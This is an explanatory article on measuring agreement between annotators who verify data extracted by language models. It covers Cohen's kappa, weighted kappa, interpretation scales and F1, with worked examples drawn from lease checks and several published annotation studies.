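# Agreement between annotators who check machine-extracted data: Cohen's kappa, shared items and disagreement

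## The checking task and how Cohen's kappa measures agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who label the same material separately give it the same labels. Social scientists were already publishing formulas for it in the 1950s, medical researchers use it to compare diagnoses, and computational linguists took it up in the 1990s. Companies and research groups now also use it when people check facts, values or labels that a language model has extracted from documents. These checks are of little use unless a second person checking the same output would mostly reach the same conclusions. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It compares how often two people agreed with how often they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each person used each label.

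### The task and its vocabulary

Suppose a property company has 50 leases. A language model reads each one and fills in four fields: the tenant's name, the start date, the monthly rent and the notice period. Two people, A and B, separately check all 200 entries against the leases and mark each one correct or wrong.

A and B are annotators, people who check model outputs against the source. An item is the single thing an annotator judges, here one field of one lease. A verdict is the label an annotator gives an item, and a flag is a verdict that the model's output is wrong. The annotators are doing verification, which means they judge the model's answer with that answer in view. In independent extraction, a person instead reads the lease and writes down the notice period without seeing the model's entry, and the two entries are then compared. Verification is usually quicker, but it exposes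 annotators to anchoring, the tendency of a displayed answer to pull their judgement towards it.

Few projects can pay two people to judge every item, so most divide the items among annotators and give only some to more than one person. These shared items are called the overlap. In the lease example, the overlap is all 200 fields. When A and B give different verdicts on an item, they discuss it or another person decides, so that the item has one final verdict. This process is called adjudication. Agreement is calculated from the verdicts given before adjudication, because afterwards there are no disagreements left to count.

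### Agreement, truth and the model's accuracy

People who report such checks often confuse three separate questions: whether A and B agree, whether their verdicts are true, and whether the model is accurate. Suppose a lease sets a notice period of three months for the first five years and six months after that, and the model has entered "three months". The company's instructions require the full term, so the entry is wrong. A and B both stop reading after the first clause and mark the entry correct, so they agree on a false verdict.

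Other combinations are also possible. If a model got half its fields wrong and two careful annotators caught every error, they would agree perfectly, and correctly, about a very poor extraction. If the model got every field right but two tired annotators flagged different entries by mistake, their low agreement would reflect errors in the checking rather than the quality of the model.

Reliability is the consistency with which annotators apply a scheme, and validity is whether the resulting labels capture the truth. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. But good agreement "cannot ensure validity", they write, since two witnesses of an event may share a prejudice. James (2026),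 in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, while low agreement may come from material that is itself ambiguous. High agreement in the lease check would therefore be a reason to go on and ask whether the labels are true, but it would not show that they are.

### Counting agreement

Here is what A and B did with the 200 fields.

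| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| **A: wrong** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of overlap items on which two annotators give the same verdict. A and B agreed that 150 fields were correct and 20 were wrong, which is 170 of 200 fields, or 85%.

That figure limits how accurate the annotators can be. If every field has one true verdict, each of the 30 disagreements contains exactly one false verdict. At least 30 of their 400 verdicts are therefore false, so their average accuracy is at most 92.5%. The figure doesn't set a matching lower limit, because both annotators could be wrong on any number of the 170 fields where they agreed.

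The totals in the table's margins show prevalence, which is how common a verdict is among the items. The prevalence of "wrong" was 20% in A's verdicts and 15% in B's. The table can also be used to calculate specific agreement, which is agreement on one verdict alone. A flagged 40 fields as wrong and B flagged 30, for a total of 70 flags. Both annotators flagged the same 20 fields, which accounts for 40 of the 70 flags, so specific agreement on "wrong" is 57%. For "correct", the same calculation gives 300 out of 330, or 91%. The overall agreement of 85% does not show that A and B agree much better on which entries are correct than on which are wrong.

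A worse problem is that percent agreement includes matches that would occur even if one observer never examined the subjects. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, shows this with invented data on 100 subjects. One observer answers "yes" for 20 of them and "no" for 80. A second observer has the same totals and matches the first on 80 subjects. A third answers "no" every time and also matches the first on 80, so percent agreement does not distinguish this observer from the second, who examined the subjects. A fourth observer gives 20 "yes" answers that are unrelated to the first observer's answers, and still matches on 68 subjects.

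The number of labels also affects how often annotators agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people who pick at random between equally likely labels will agree half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three. A check with the verdicts "correct" and "wrong" therefore produces more chance agreement than one that also allows "partly correct", even if the annotators are no more careful.

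For the same reason, readers cannot interpret a percentage agreement without the label frequencies. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page on the same statistic, gives the example of people who rate cases as "appropriate" or not. If they call 80% of cases appropriate, chance produces 68% agreement, and a reader who does not know the 80% cannot tell whether the ratings had any validity. Printing the full two-by-two table gives readers the label frequencies in four numbers.

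### From percent agreement to kappa

Cohen's remedy was to work out how much agreement would come for free and take it off. The formula is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement, as a proportion, and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance. Po is the 0.85 already worked out.

Pe is the proportion of fields on which A and B would agree if A still said "correct" to 80% of fields and B to 85%, but their verdicts were unconnected. The probability that two unconnected events occur together is the product of their separate probabilities. Both would therefore say "correct" on 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the fields and "wrong" on 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of them, which gives Pe = 0.71. Out of 200 fields, that is 136 joint "corrects" and 6 joint "wrongs", or 142 agreements.

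The top of the fraction, Po − Pe, is the agreement that A and B achieved beyond chance, which is 0.85 − 0.71 = 0.14, or 28 fields. The bottom, 1 − Pe, is the most they could have achieved beyond chance, which is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, or 58 fields. Kappa is the ratio of the two, 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48, so A and B achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two annotators beyond what their own label frequencies would produce by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is sometimes easier to use the equivalent formula 1 − kappa = (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe), which is the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. A and B disagreed on 30 fields and would be expected to disagree on 58 by chance, so 1 − kappa is 30/58, or 0.52, and kappa is 0.48.

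"Chance" here means the agreement expected if A and B's verdicts were unconnected but had the same frequencies. Kappa uses this as its zero point without supposing that A and B were guessing, and the underlying assumption of independence has drawn a good deal of criticism. Artstein and Poesio compare three coefficients that share the formula and differ only in Pe. The oldest, S, is based on the assumption that all labels are equally likely, which gives a Pe of 0.50 and a result of 0.70 for the lease fields. Scott's pi uses one common set of label frequencies for both annotators, so A's 80% and B's 85% are pooled into 82.5%. Pe is then 0.711 and pi is 0.48, the same as kappa to two decimals.

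So the large difference is between assuming equal label frequencies, as S does, and estimating them from the data, as pi and kappa do. Adding labels that nobody uses raises S, so it is a poor alternative for anyone unhappy with a low kappa. Pi and kappa usually differ only slightly. Kappa calculates Pe from each annotator's own frequencies, so if one annotator is stricter than the other, part of the resulting disagreement is attributed to chance and does not lower the score. Most projects measure agreement on a small set of shared items to show that a much larger set, in which each item was checked by only one annotator, is reliable. For that purpose Artstein and Poesio prefer pi or Klaus Krippendorff's closely related alpha, because a difference in strictness will affect those single verdicts and ought to lower the score. Their argument seems right for extraction checks. In practice people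 report Cohen's kappa, which makes little difference when two annotators' totals are as close as 40 flags and 30 flags. Cohen's kappa takes exactly two annotators, but there are generalisations for three or more, such as Fleiss' kappa.

### Values of one, zero and below zero

Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on every item and 0 when they agree exactly as often as their label frequencies predict. Bland's observer who always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0 against the first observer, and so does the one whose answers are unrelated to the first observer's. The one who looked gets 0.37. Unless agreement is perfect, kappa is always lower than percent agreement, so the drop from 0.85 agreement to a kappa of 0.48 in the lease example does not indicate a problem.

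A kappa below 0 means that the annotators agree less often than they would if their verdicts were unconnected. This can happen by chance when there are few items, but with many it suggests that the two are working from opposed rules. For example, one annotator may have taken "1" to mean "the entry is right" and the other "there is an error here", which is usually easy to see in the table. The lowest possible kappa is −1. When the annotators agree on nothing, kappa equals −Pe/(1 − Pe), and their label frequencies cannot then push Pe above one half. Bland gives this expression for the lowest possible value but incorrectly concludes that kappa may take any negative value.

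The range of possible kappa values for a particular pair is narrowed further by how often each annotator uses each label. A flagged 40 fields and B flagged 30, so they would have disagreed on ten fields even if A had flagged every field that B did. Po would then have been 0.95 and kappa 0.83. If they had flagged no fields in common, kappa would have been −0.21. A score of 0.48 looks somewhat better against a maximum of 0.83 than against a maximum of 1, and the difference of 0.17 between those maximums arises entirely because A flagged more fields than B. Kappa also depends on how common errors are. When nearly every extraction is correct, it can fall close to zero even though the annotators agree about almost everything.

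### Weighted kappa for ordered labels

When there are three or more ordered verdicts, some disagreements are worse than others. If A calls an entry "correct", a verdict of "partly correct" from B is closer to A's than "wrong" would be, but the ordinary formula counts both as complete disagreement. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit. The researcher assigns each pair of labels a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical labels, and includes the weights when computing both Po and Pe. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

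Suppose A and B had used three labels on the same 200 fields, so that their "wrong" verdicts divide into "partly correct" and "wrong":

| | B: correct | B: partly correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 150 | 8 | 2 | 160 |
| **A: partly correct** | 16 | 8 | 3 | 27 |
| **A: wrong** | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| **Total** | 170 | 19 | 11 | 200 |

The two annotators now give identical labels to 164 fields. Po is 0.82 and Pe is 0.696. Unweighted kappa has dropped from 0.48 to 0.41 because the finer scale gives them more ways to disagree.

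Of the 36 disagreements, 30 are between neighbouring labels. In the other 6, one annotator said "correct" and the other "wrong". Linear weights, which fall in equal steps as labels get further apart, give half credit to each of the 30 and none to the 6, so the weighted Po rises to 0.895. The weighted Pe also rises, to 0.799, because annotators sometimes choose neighbouring labels by chance, and kappa becomes 0.48. Quadratic weights penalise distant disagreements more heavily relative to near ones. On a three-label scale they give neighbouring labels three quarters of full credit, which raises kappa to 0.55.

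The weights alone raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.55, so a weighted kappa means little unless the report also gives the weights. Whoever runs the check should fix them before seeing the verdicts. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, recommend plain kappa when all disagreements are equally serious and weighted kappa when someone can specify how serious each one is. In their invented data on 200 cases, kappa rises from 0.429 without weights to 0.508 with them. The labels in that example have no natural order, and the weights express how much each confusion matters. An extraction check can use weights in the same way. For example, confusing "wrong value" with "value missing from the source" might deserve more credit than confusing either with "correct".

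### How high is high enough

Most people who compute a kappa then look up what to call it. The scale they find nearly always comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. It appears below beside a variant by the statistician Douglas Altman, which Bland reproduces and prefers because the label "almost perfect" seems too good to be true.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
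|---|---|---|
| above 0.80 | almost perfect | very good |
| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | substantial | good |
| above 0.40, up to 0.60 | moderate | moderate |
| above 0.20, up to 0.40 | fair | fair |
| from 0 up to 0.20 | slight | poor |
| below 0 | poor | (none) |

Landis and Koch introduced these bands while developing statistical tests, to help them discuss one example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four levels of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They gave the same diagnosis to 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. The kappas calculated from the published tables are about 0.21 and 0.30, so both count as "fair". Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for that example. They give no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose.

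Content analysts, who code texts to draw conclusions from them, expect higher agreement. Computational linguists adopted a convention from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that treats values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough only for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff was writing about alpha, but alpha and kappa are nearly equal for unordered labels. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff was cautious about the 0.67 threshold even then, and by 2004 was describing 0.800 as "a pretty low standard". They also cite a 2002 textbook by Kimberly Neuendorf, which finds that 0.90 would satisfy everyone and 0.80 would do in most situations, with no consensus below that.

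The lease check's 0.48 is therefore "moderate" by one convention and well short of usable by another. Neither convention is based on how the verdicts will be used, which ought to decide whether 0.48 is good enough. If the company only wants to know whether the model gets roughly a tenth or roughly half of its fields wrong, two annotators with a kappa of 0.48 can probably answer that. If it plans to correct each flagged lease and trust the rest, the 30 fields on which A and B differ are a problem, because one of them would have got each field wrong working alone. Bland makes much the same point about clinical uses, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". James reports a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from repeating the annotation. A kappa from 200 items also has a wide margin of error, so fine distinctions between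 bands are pointless.

Statistical significance does not help in judging agreement. Software often prints a p-value for the hypothesis that kappa is zero, but with a few hundred items, nearly any serious pair of annotators will get a significant result. Cohen called it trivial to know that agreement is better than chance, because one usually expects far more than that from a measurement.

### A published check: judgeWEL

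*Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe, 2026) describes judgeWEL, a collection of Luxembourgish sentences with labels on dates and on the names of people, organisations, places and a few other things. Software produced the labels, mostly by following the links in Wikipedia articles to a database that records what kind of thing each article is about, and a language model filled in some of what the links missed. Many labels were wrong or incomplete, so the team had several language models judge the sentences to filter them. To find out which model to trust, the team also had two native speakers judge 500 of the sentences.

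To verify the labels, the annotators saw each sentence with its labels and decided whether to keep or discard it. They followed the same instructions as the models, which required the labels to be correct, complete and attached to the right words. An item was a whole sentence, so one bad label was enough to discard it. Each annotator took six hours, or about 43 seconds a sentence.

The two annotators gave the same verdict on 414 of the 500 sentences, so Po is 0.828. Their kappa was 0.66. The paper does not give Pe, but it can be calculated from these figures. Dividing the observed disagreement, 0.172, by 1 − 0.66 = 0.34 gives an expected disagreement of 0.506, so Pe is about 0.49. Two people who gave each verdict as often as these annotators did, but independently of each other, would be expected to agree on roughly 247 sentences.

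The kappa for judgeWEL is much higher than the lease check's, although its percent agreement is slightly lower (83% against 85%), because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In the lease example, most verdicts are "correct", so the agreement expected by chance is 71%. The Luxembourgish annotators used both labels often, which lowers that figure to about half, so a similar percent agreement gives a higher kappa.

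The implied Pe also shows that one annotator was more lenient than the other. After they settled their disagreements by consensus, they kept 182 sentences, or 36%. If each annotator had kept 36%, Pe would have been 0.54 and kappa 0.63. Assuming that consensus didn't change the verdicts they already agreed on, a kappa of 0.66 means that one annotator kept at least about 40 more sentences than the other. A two-by-two table in the paper would have shown this difference directly. The same arithmetic can reveal errors. A later passage in the paper puts the number of sentences on which the annotators agreed at 388. With two labels and 388 agreements out of 500, kappa cannot exceed about 0.57, so the reported 0.66 is consistent only with the figure of 414.

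A kappa of 0.66 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but just short of supporting even tentative conclusions by the convention from content analysis. It measures agreement between the two annotators, not the quality of the machine's labels. That quality looks much worse, since the annotators ended up rejecting 318 of the 500 sentences. The study had no outside answer key to check their verdicts against, and the final human label was whatever the same two people settled on.

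The kappas for GPT-5 and the human annotators measure different comparisons. GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, matched the consensus on 405 sentences (81%), with a kappa of 0.62. Plum and colleagues describe this as approaching the human level of 0.66, but that figure compares the two annotators with each other rather than with the consensus. Because there were only two labels, settling each of the 86 disagreements meant choosing one annotator's label, so the annotators matched the consensus on 457 sentences on average (91%). Their role in making the consensus raises that figure, but the gap between them and the model is wider than the two kappas suggest.

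The lowest kappa on the list is −0.29, for Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google that matched the consensus on 177 sentences. This value pointed to a specific error, although Bland holds that only values between 0 and 1 have any useful meaning. Gemma discarded all 60 sentences in the sample that contained no names and rightly carried no labels, apparently because it treated the absence of labels as a labelling error.

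## Choosing the item, the labels and the instructions

Whoever sets up a check decides what the annotators will judge, which verdicts they can give and how they should treat doubtful cases. These decisions can affect agreement as much as the annotators' care does. In the lease check, "three months" was wrong because the company's instructions required the full notice term. Without that instruction, one careful annotator could accept the entry and another could flag it, and rereading the lease would not show which of them was right.

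### Record, field, list entry or span

An item can be a whole record, such as a lease, or a single field in it. If a field holds several answers, such as the names of three tenants, each answer can be an item. Annotators can also mark spans, or stretches of text, such as the words in a hospital letter that describe a fall.

The size of the item affects what an accuracy figure means. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three commercial models with web search wrote references for 931 scientific papers in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. A reference had 8.3 applicable fields on average, so if errors had been spread randomly across fields, only about 23% of references would have had no errors. The actual share was higher because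 errors clustered in the same references, so it could not have been calculated from the field accuracy alone.

Agreement also depends on the size of the item. Suppose A and B had given one verdict per lease, "correct" only if all four fields were correct, and that errors and disagreements fell on the four fields independently. With the frequencies in their table, they would agree on about 35 of the 50 leases, or 70%, compared with 85% of the fields. Kappa would be 0.41 instead of 0.48. On about two of those 35 leases, both would have answered "incorrect" but flagged different fields.

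For extraction, the field is usually a better item than the whole lease. An annotator who judges a whole lease has to check every field anyway, and the company can combine field verdicts into lease verdicts later but cannot do the reverse.

Separate verdicts also show which fields annotators disagree on. For *M4FC* (2025), a dataset about misleading images, OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 17 fields from each fact-checking article, and pairs of paid annotators marked every field correct or wrong. Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, ranged from 0.81 on the fact-checkers' ruling to 0.32 on the date claimed for the image. Randolph's kappa treats all labels as equally likely, as S does. Its values can be compared between fields, but they are higher than Cohen's kappa when most verdicts are "correct".

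Much of the disagreement about dates came from empty fields. GPT-4o wrote "not enough information" when it found no date, and the annotators had to decide whether the article contained one. In 43.0% of cases at least one annotator thought it did, but both thought so in only 12.3%. Without the "not enough information" entries, agreement on the date rises from 0.32 to 0.62. The instructions need to specify whether an article gives a date if it describes a photograph as showing "last week's floods", because an annotator who may work out a date from the context will flag many more empty fields than one who may not.

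When an answer is a list, annotators can judge the whole list or each entry. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of labelled car adverts, annotators verified links to car features and could accept several links in one task. Pairs of annotators accepted exactly the same set only 52.5% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.641. Kappa cannot exceed percent agreement on the same verdicts, so this value must come from a more lenient comparison, such as one that gives credit for overlapping sets. Readers need both numbers and the definition of a match used for each.

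### Two labels or several

Every extra label adds a boundary on which annotators can differ. In *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, three annotators sorted health web pages into five classes of reliability, but they could not consistently separate "probably" from "possibly" on either the reliable or the unreliable side. The study then merged the classes into three (reliable, unreliable and unable to determine). Kappa rose in all nine comparisons (three pairs of annotators on each of three sets of pages), from between 0.11 and 0.32 to between 0.22 and 0.59.

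Merging labels afterwards does not always help so much. In *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, physicians and a non-medical expert judged whether sentences in medical records negated a condition, with "ambiguous" as a middle label. The researchers later merged "ambiguous" with "affirmed", leaving two groups, and agreement on sentences containing a negating word was 87.4%, with a kappa of 0.745. But in 72% of the remaining disagreements, one of the two annotators had originally chosen "ambiguous". The non-medical expert had used that label for 99 sentences and the physicians for 71. The annotators had different ideas of how much doubt made a sentence ambiguous, and merging the labels did not remove these differences.

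A "cannot tell" label is worth having in an extraction check because without it annotators must guess when a scan is illegible or a contract contradicts itself. The instructions should limit the label to named situations like these and specify whether the analysis will count it as a flag, count it as a separate verdict or leave the item out.

Graded labels can look more precise than they are when the grades depend on percentages. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, had two annotators grade what three models had extracted from 36 studies of sepsis treatment. The annotators compared each extraction with one that people had made, and chose between no error, minor error and major error. For background information, such as who was eligible for a trial, the grades were roughly these:

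| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| No error | about 80% or more of the information is correct and complete |
| Minor error | about 60% or more is correct, but 20% to 40% is missing or inaccurate |
| Major error | more than half is missing, or any critical information is wrong, missing or invented |

The "no error" grade therefore allows a fifth of the information to be missing. An extraction with 55% of the information correct fits none of the grades, unless the error concerns something critical.

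More fundamentally, the scheme does not define what the percentages count. Suppose a trial admitted adults with an infection and low blood pressure who had reached hospital within the past day, and the model left out the time limit. One annotator counts four conditions, finds three of them and records a minor error at 75%. Another counts "reached hospital" and "within the past day" separately, finds four out of five and records no error at 80%. A third thinks the time limit is critical and records a major error. All three have followed the scheme. Oami and colleagues explain that they set the thresholds pragmatically because no standard existed. A list of the facts required in each field would have let the annotators count the same things.

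The grades for outcomes, such as the number of deaths, are defined without percentages. "No error" means that the numbers are right, a minor error is something like rounding, and a major error could change the conclusions of an analysis. Annotators agreed less on these grades than on the grades for descriptions, even though numbers ought to be easier to compare. The table gives percent agreement for each model's extractions and rough kappa values calculated from the published figures.

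| Model | Background: agreement | Background: rough kappa | Outcomes: agreement | Outcomes: rough kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 89.9% | 0.66 | 75.8% | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.6% | 0.62 | 84.6% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.9% | 0.77 | 87.2% | 0.68 |

The agreement figures cover only whether both annotators saw an error, so "minor" from one and "major" from the other counts as agreement. The kappa calculation assumes that each annotator found errors at the same rate as in the final results. The models date from 2024, and their error rates matter here only because they determine how much agreement to expect by chance.

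Oami and colleagues do not explain why annotators agreed more on background information than on outcomes. The models made more errors on outcomes, which lowers chance agreement and therefore percent agreement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rough kappas are lower for outcomes too. The tolerance in the background grades may explain some of the rest. If one annotator overlooks a missing detail in a long description, both can still choose "no error", but if one overlooks a wrong digit in an outcome, they disagree. Trial reports also give outcomes at several times and for several groups of patients. Oami and colleagues mention this as a likely reason for the models' mistakes, and it could confuse annotators as well. If the tolerance is responsible, the higher agreement on background information is little evidence of how carefully the annotators read it.

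### What counts as correct

Annotators can still disagree when there are only two labels if they have different ideas of what "correct" covers. Work, Bentley and Schlegel presented such a case in *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction* at ISPOR Europe 2025, a health economics conference. Their company, Reliant AI, had three people check 72 data points that a language model had extracted from the abstracts of epidemiology papers. Each data point belonged to one of four fields: the type of measure, its value, the medical condition or a description of the population. The annotators could see the abstracts and judged whether each extraction was correct. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.204.

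The annotators disagreed most about the population descriptions, probably because they had different views of which details an extraction had to include. Suppose an abstract describes "1,200 women aged 50 to 69 who attended breast screening in Norway" and the model extracts "women aged 50 to 69". The extraction is true, but it is correct only if the field doesn't have to include the country and the setting. Annotators who had to guess whether those details were required would guess differently.

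That explanation works less well for the type of measure, which has only two categories but also produced substantial disagreement. A short answer can still need a rule, for example when an abstract uses a term loosely and the numbers suggest another one. The conference abstract gives neither percent agreement nor the share of extractions judged correct, so it is unclear how much the rarity of one verdict lowered kappa. The ranking of the four fields is also uncertain because they share just 72 data points. The annotators later went through every disagreement and gave their reasons, which someone could use to write better instructions.

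The choice of matching rule can change the model's apparent accuracy by more than the difference between two models. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the author field was correct in 90.7% of references if only the first author's surname had to match, and in 79.6% if all the surnames did. In a third of the references that failed only the stricter test, the model had shortened the list of authors. In another 27%, the names differed only in formatting, such as the coding of an accent or the position of a prefix. Human annotators told only to "check the authors" would have to decide for themselves whether to accept a shortened list or a difference in formatting.

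A "partly correct" label needs the most explanation. In the same study, a human annotator and a language model labelled 521 fields that simple matching rules had failed to settle. Both were to label an entry "partly correct" if it overlapped meaningfully with the true value, "substituted" if it didn't but clearly came from a different paper, and "fabricated" otherwise. They gave the same label to 419 fields (80.4%), with a kappa of 0.67.

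The disagreements were concentrated in two fields, the publication type and the DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. When the model under test had written "miscellaneous" for a journal article, the human labeled it partly correct, because the types were related, and the judging model labeled it fabricated. They disagreed this way on 37 of 39 such fields. A paper can have one DOI as a preprint and another in a journal, and if a reference gave the wrong one, the human labeled it partly correct and the judging model labeled it substituted.

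The study attributes 66 of the 102 disagreements to these two patterns, 37 to publication types and 29 to DOIs, but its own cross-table contradicts this. The model chose "substituted" and the human chose "partly correct" for only 16 fields of any kind, so the two patterns can explain at most 53 disagreements. That is still about half, and two sentences in the instructions could have prevented them.

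Leaving out publication type and DOI raises kappa to 0.84. This helps locate the problem, but 0.84 measures agreement on only the other seven fields. To show that clearer rules solved the problem, the human and the model would have to label new publication types and DOIs under those rules.

Instructions can also fail when two fields have similar names. Annotators for *M4FC* had to judge both the "claimed event", which a misleading post said an image showed, and the "event" that it really showed. In one example, a post said a photograph showed a protest in Kerala, but it was taken at a protest in Dhaka. GPT-4o had extracted the claimed event correctly, but both annotators flagged it, apparently because they were thinking of the real event. They had passed demanding attention tests, so carelessness is unlikely. Because both made the same mistake, agreement statistics would count it as agreement.

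There were probably many more false flags. At least one annotator flagged about 24% of the fields, but when the team later checked the whole test set by hand, it found errors in only 0.7% of the labels. The team concluded that GPT-4o understood the task better than the annotators did. But GPT-4o also had more help, because its prompt explained each field with a question, such as "What event is being shown in the image, according to the claim?", while the form on which annotators entered their verdicts showed only the field names. Printing the model's question beside each field would be an easy way to find out how much of the difference came from the form.

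### Fields that depend on one another

A single mistake can make several fields wrong. If a model reads the wrong lease, the tenant, start date, rent and notice period will probably all be wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the DOI was wrong in 98% of cases where the journal or conference was wrong. The title was wrong in 71% of cases where the author was wrong, but the author was wrong in only 33% of cases where the title was wrong, because many titles had small errors of their own.

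Verdicts can depend on one another in the same way even when the model has made no mistake. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) ran language models over 14,171 research papers to extract information about how researchers evaluate natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computers. The first question was whether a paper dealt with NLG at all. Three more were whether it evaluated the text with automatic metrics, with language models as judges or with people. If the first answer was no, the other three had to be no as well.

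To test the extraction, two people separately answered the questions for each of 110 papers, and a third settled any disagreements. The final human answers matched the models' combined answers on 77.3% of papers for the first question, 74.5% for the second and 90.0% for the fourth. Among papers where humans and models agreed on the first question, agreement was 92.5% on the second and 96.2% on the fourth, so the 74.5% figure does not by itself show that automatic metrics are hard to recognise.

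These percentages fit a group of 80 papers that both sides had classified as NLG. If that is the right group, 22 of the 28 disagreements about automatic metrics and 8 of the 11 about human evaluation arose outside it. Most of these disagreements repeated the disagreement about whether the paper belonged in the study. A better definition of NLG would have improved several answers, whereas clearer instructions for recognising automatic metrics would have made little difference.

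Disagreement on one question can also lead annotators to disagree on later ones. In *Answers to Health Questions*, two clinicians judged whether an internet search result answered a health question, and then whether the answer was relevant and valid. When they differed on the first judgment, they tended to differ on the later ones too. Sometimes both saw the same weakness in a result but recorded it at different steps, one by rejecting the result as an answer and the other by accepting it and then marking it invalid.

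A check with dependent fields should therefore start with the field the others depend on. The instructions can tell annotators who flag that field to mark the rest "not applicable" instead of flagging each one. Agreement on the later fields then covers only the items where both annotators judged those fields, and the report should give the number of these items beside the agreement figure. Annotators can instead judge every field separately against the source, which keeps all the items but counts one misunderstanding several times. Either method can work if every annotator uses the same one.

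### Lists and spans: F1 between annotators

Calculating kappa requires all four cells of the two-by-two table, including the count of items that neither annotator marked. In the lease check, this was the 150 fields that neither A nor B flagged. For lists and spans, this count has no definite value. A 500-word text contains 125,250 stretches of consecutive words. If two annotators each mark ten, both leave nearly all the others unmarked, but it would be absurd to count that as agreement.

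The usual substitute is F1, a score that leaves this cell out. Treat the first annotator's list as if it were the truth. Precision is the share of the second annotator's entries that also appear on the first's list, and recall is the share of the first's entries that the second found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of entries on both lists, b the number on the first list only and c the number on the second list only. Exchanging the annotators swaps precision with recall and leaves F1 the same, so it doesn't matter whose list plays the part of the truth. F1 is also identical to specific agreement, so for the verdict "wrong" in the lease check it is 57%.

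Sturm, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, report figures showing how F1 and kappa are related. They used GPT-4o to find the names of cohorts (groups of people whom researchers study over time) in the abstracts of medical papers. To test this method, they had two annotators separately mark 199 abstracts for whether each mentioned at least one relevant cohort.

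| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| **First annotator: no** | 19 | 150 | 169 |
| **Total** | 45 | 154 | 199 |

Precision is 26/45 (0.58), recall is 26/30 (0.87) and F1 is 52/75 (0.69), all matching the published values. Both annotators said no on 150 abstracts. This count is known because the items are whole abstracts, so kappa can also be calculated. Observed agreement is 0.884, expected agreement is 0.691 and kappa is 0.63.

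Now suppose that the annotators had written down names instead, and had produced lists of 30 and 45 names with 26 in common. F1 would still be 0.69. Kappa would depend on how many names one supposed that both had considered and left out:

| Names that both left out | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 |
| 50 | 0.52 |
| 150 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |

The larger the number, the closer kappa comes to F1. With d for the names that both left out, kappa for a two-by-two table is

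kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d, the number of phrases both annotators left out, is very large, the terms in kappa without d hardly matter, and d cancels from the top and bottom. This leaves 2a / (2a + b + c), the formula for F1. Kappa approaches F1 because two people who each pick a few phrases from thousands will almost never pick the same one by chance, so there is little chance agreement to remove. If annotators choose from a menu of ten options, chance matches are common, but the options both left out can be counted, so kappa can be calculated.

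F1's lack of a correction for chance is therefore a small drawback for names and spans in long texts. F1 also has no standard scale of interpretation, as James points out, because it depends heavily on what counts as a match. Landis and Koch's bands do not apply to it. If one annotator marks "fell" and the other marks "fell in the bathroom", an exact-match rule treats each entry as missing from the other annotator's list, although both marked the same fall. Lists of names have the same problem. Sturm and colleagues found one cohort listed as "ABCD study", "Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study" and a mixture of the two, and needed people to decide which names belonged together. The instructions should include a rule for such variants before anyone calculates F1.

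Marking abstracts yes or no avoids the matching problem but loses some detail. Two annotators can both say yes to an abstract after noticing different cohorts in it, just as A and B could flag the same lease for different fields. In the table, the second annotator was also much readier to say yes, accepting 19 abstracts that the first had rejected, while the first accepted only 4 that the second had rejected. Both annotators and GPT-4o had the same instructions, which asked for cohorts relevant to research on aggression in young people. Most of the cohorts that GPT-4o missed were borderline or off topic, such as studies of adults. Human annotators tended to accept any named study, while GPT-4o kept to the topic, so the instructions had left "relevant" open to more than one reading.

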